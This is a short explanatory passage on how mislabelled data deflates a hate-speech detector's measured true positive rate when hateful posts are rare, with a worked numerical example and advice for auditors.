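Faulty labels distort the TPR most when real cases are rare. If 1% of posts are hateful and annotators wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as hateful, about half of the posts labelled hateful are harmless. A detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 then has a measured TPR of only 0.46, while its measured FPR stays at 0.02. An auditor who relies on the TPR should therefore have experts check the posts labelled as hateful, especially in the groups with the lowest TPRs.
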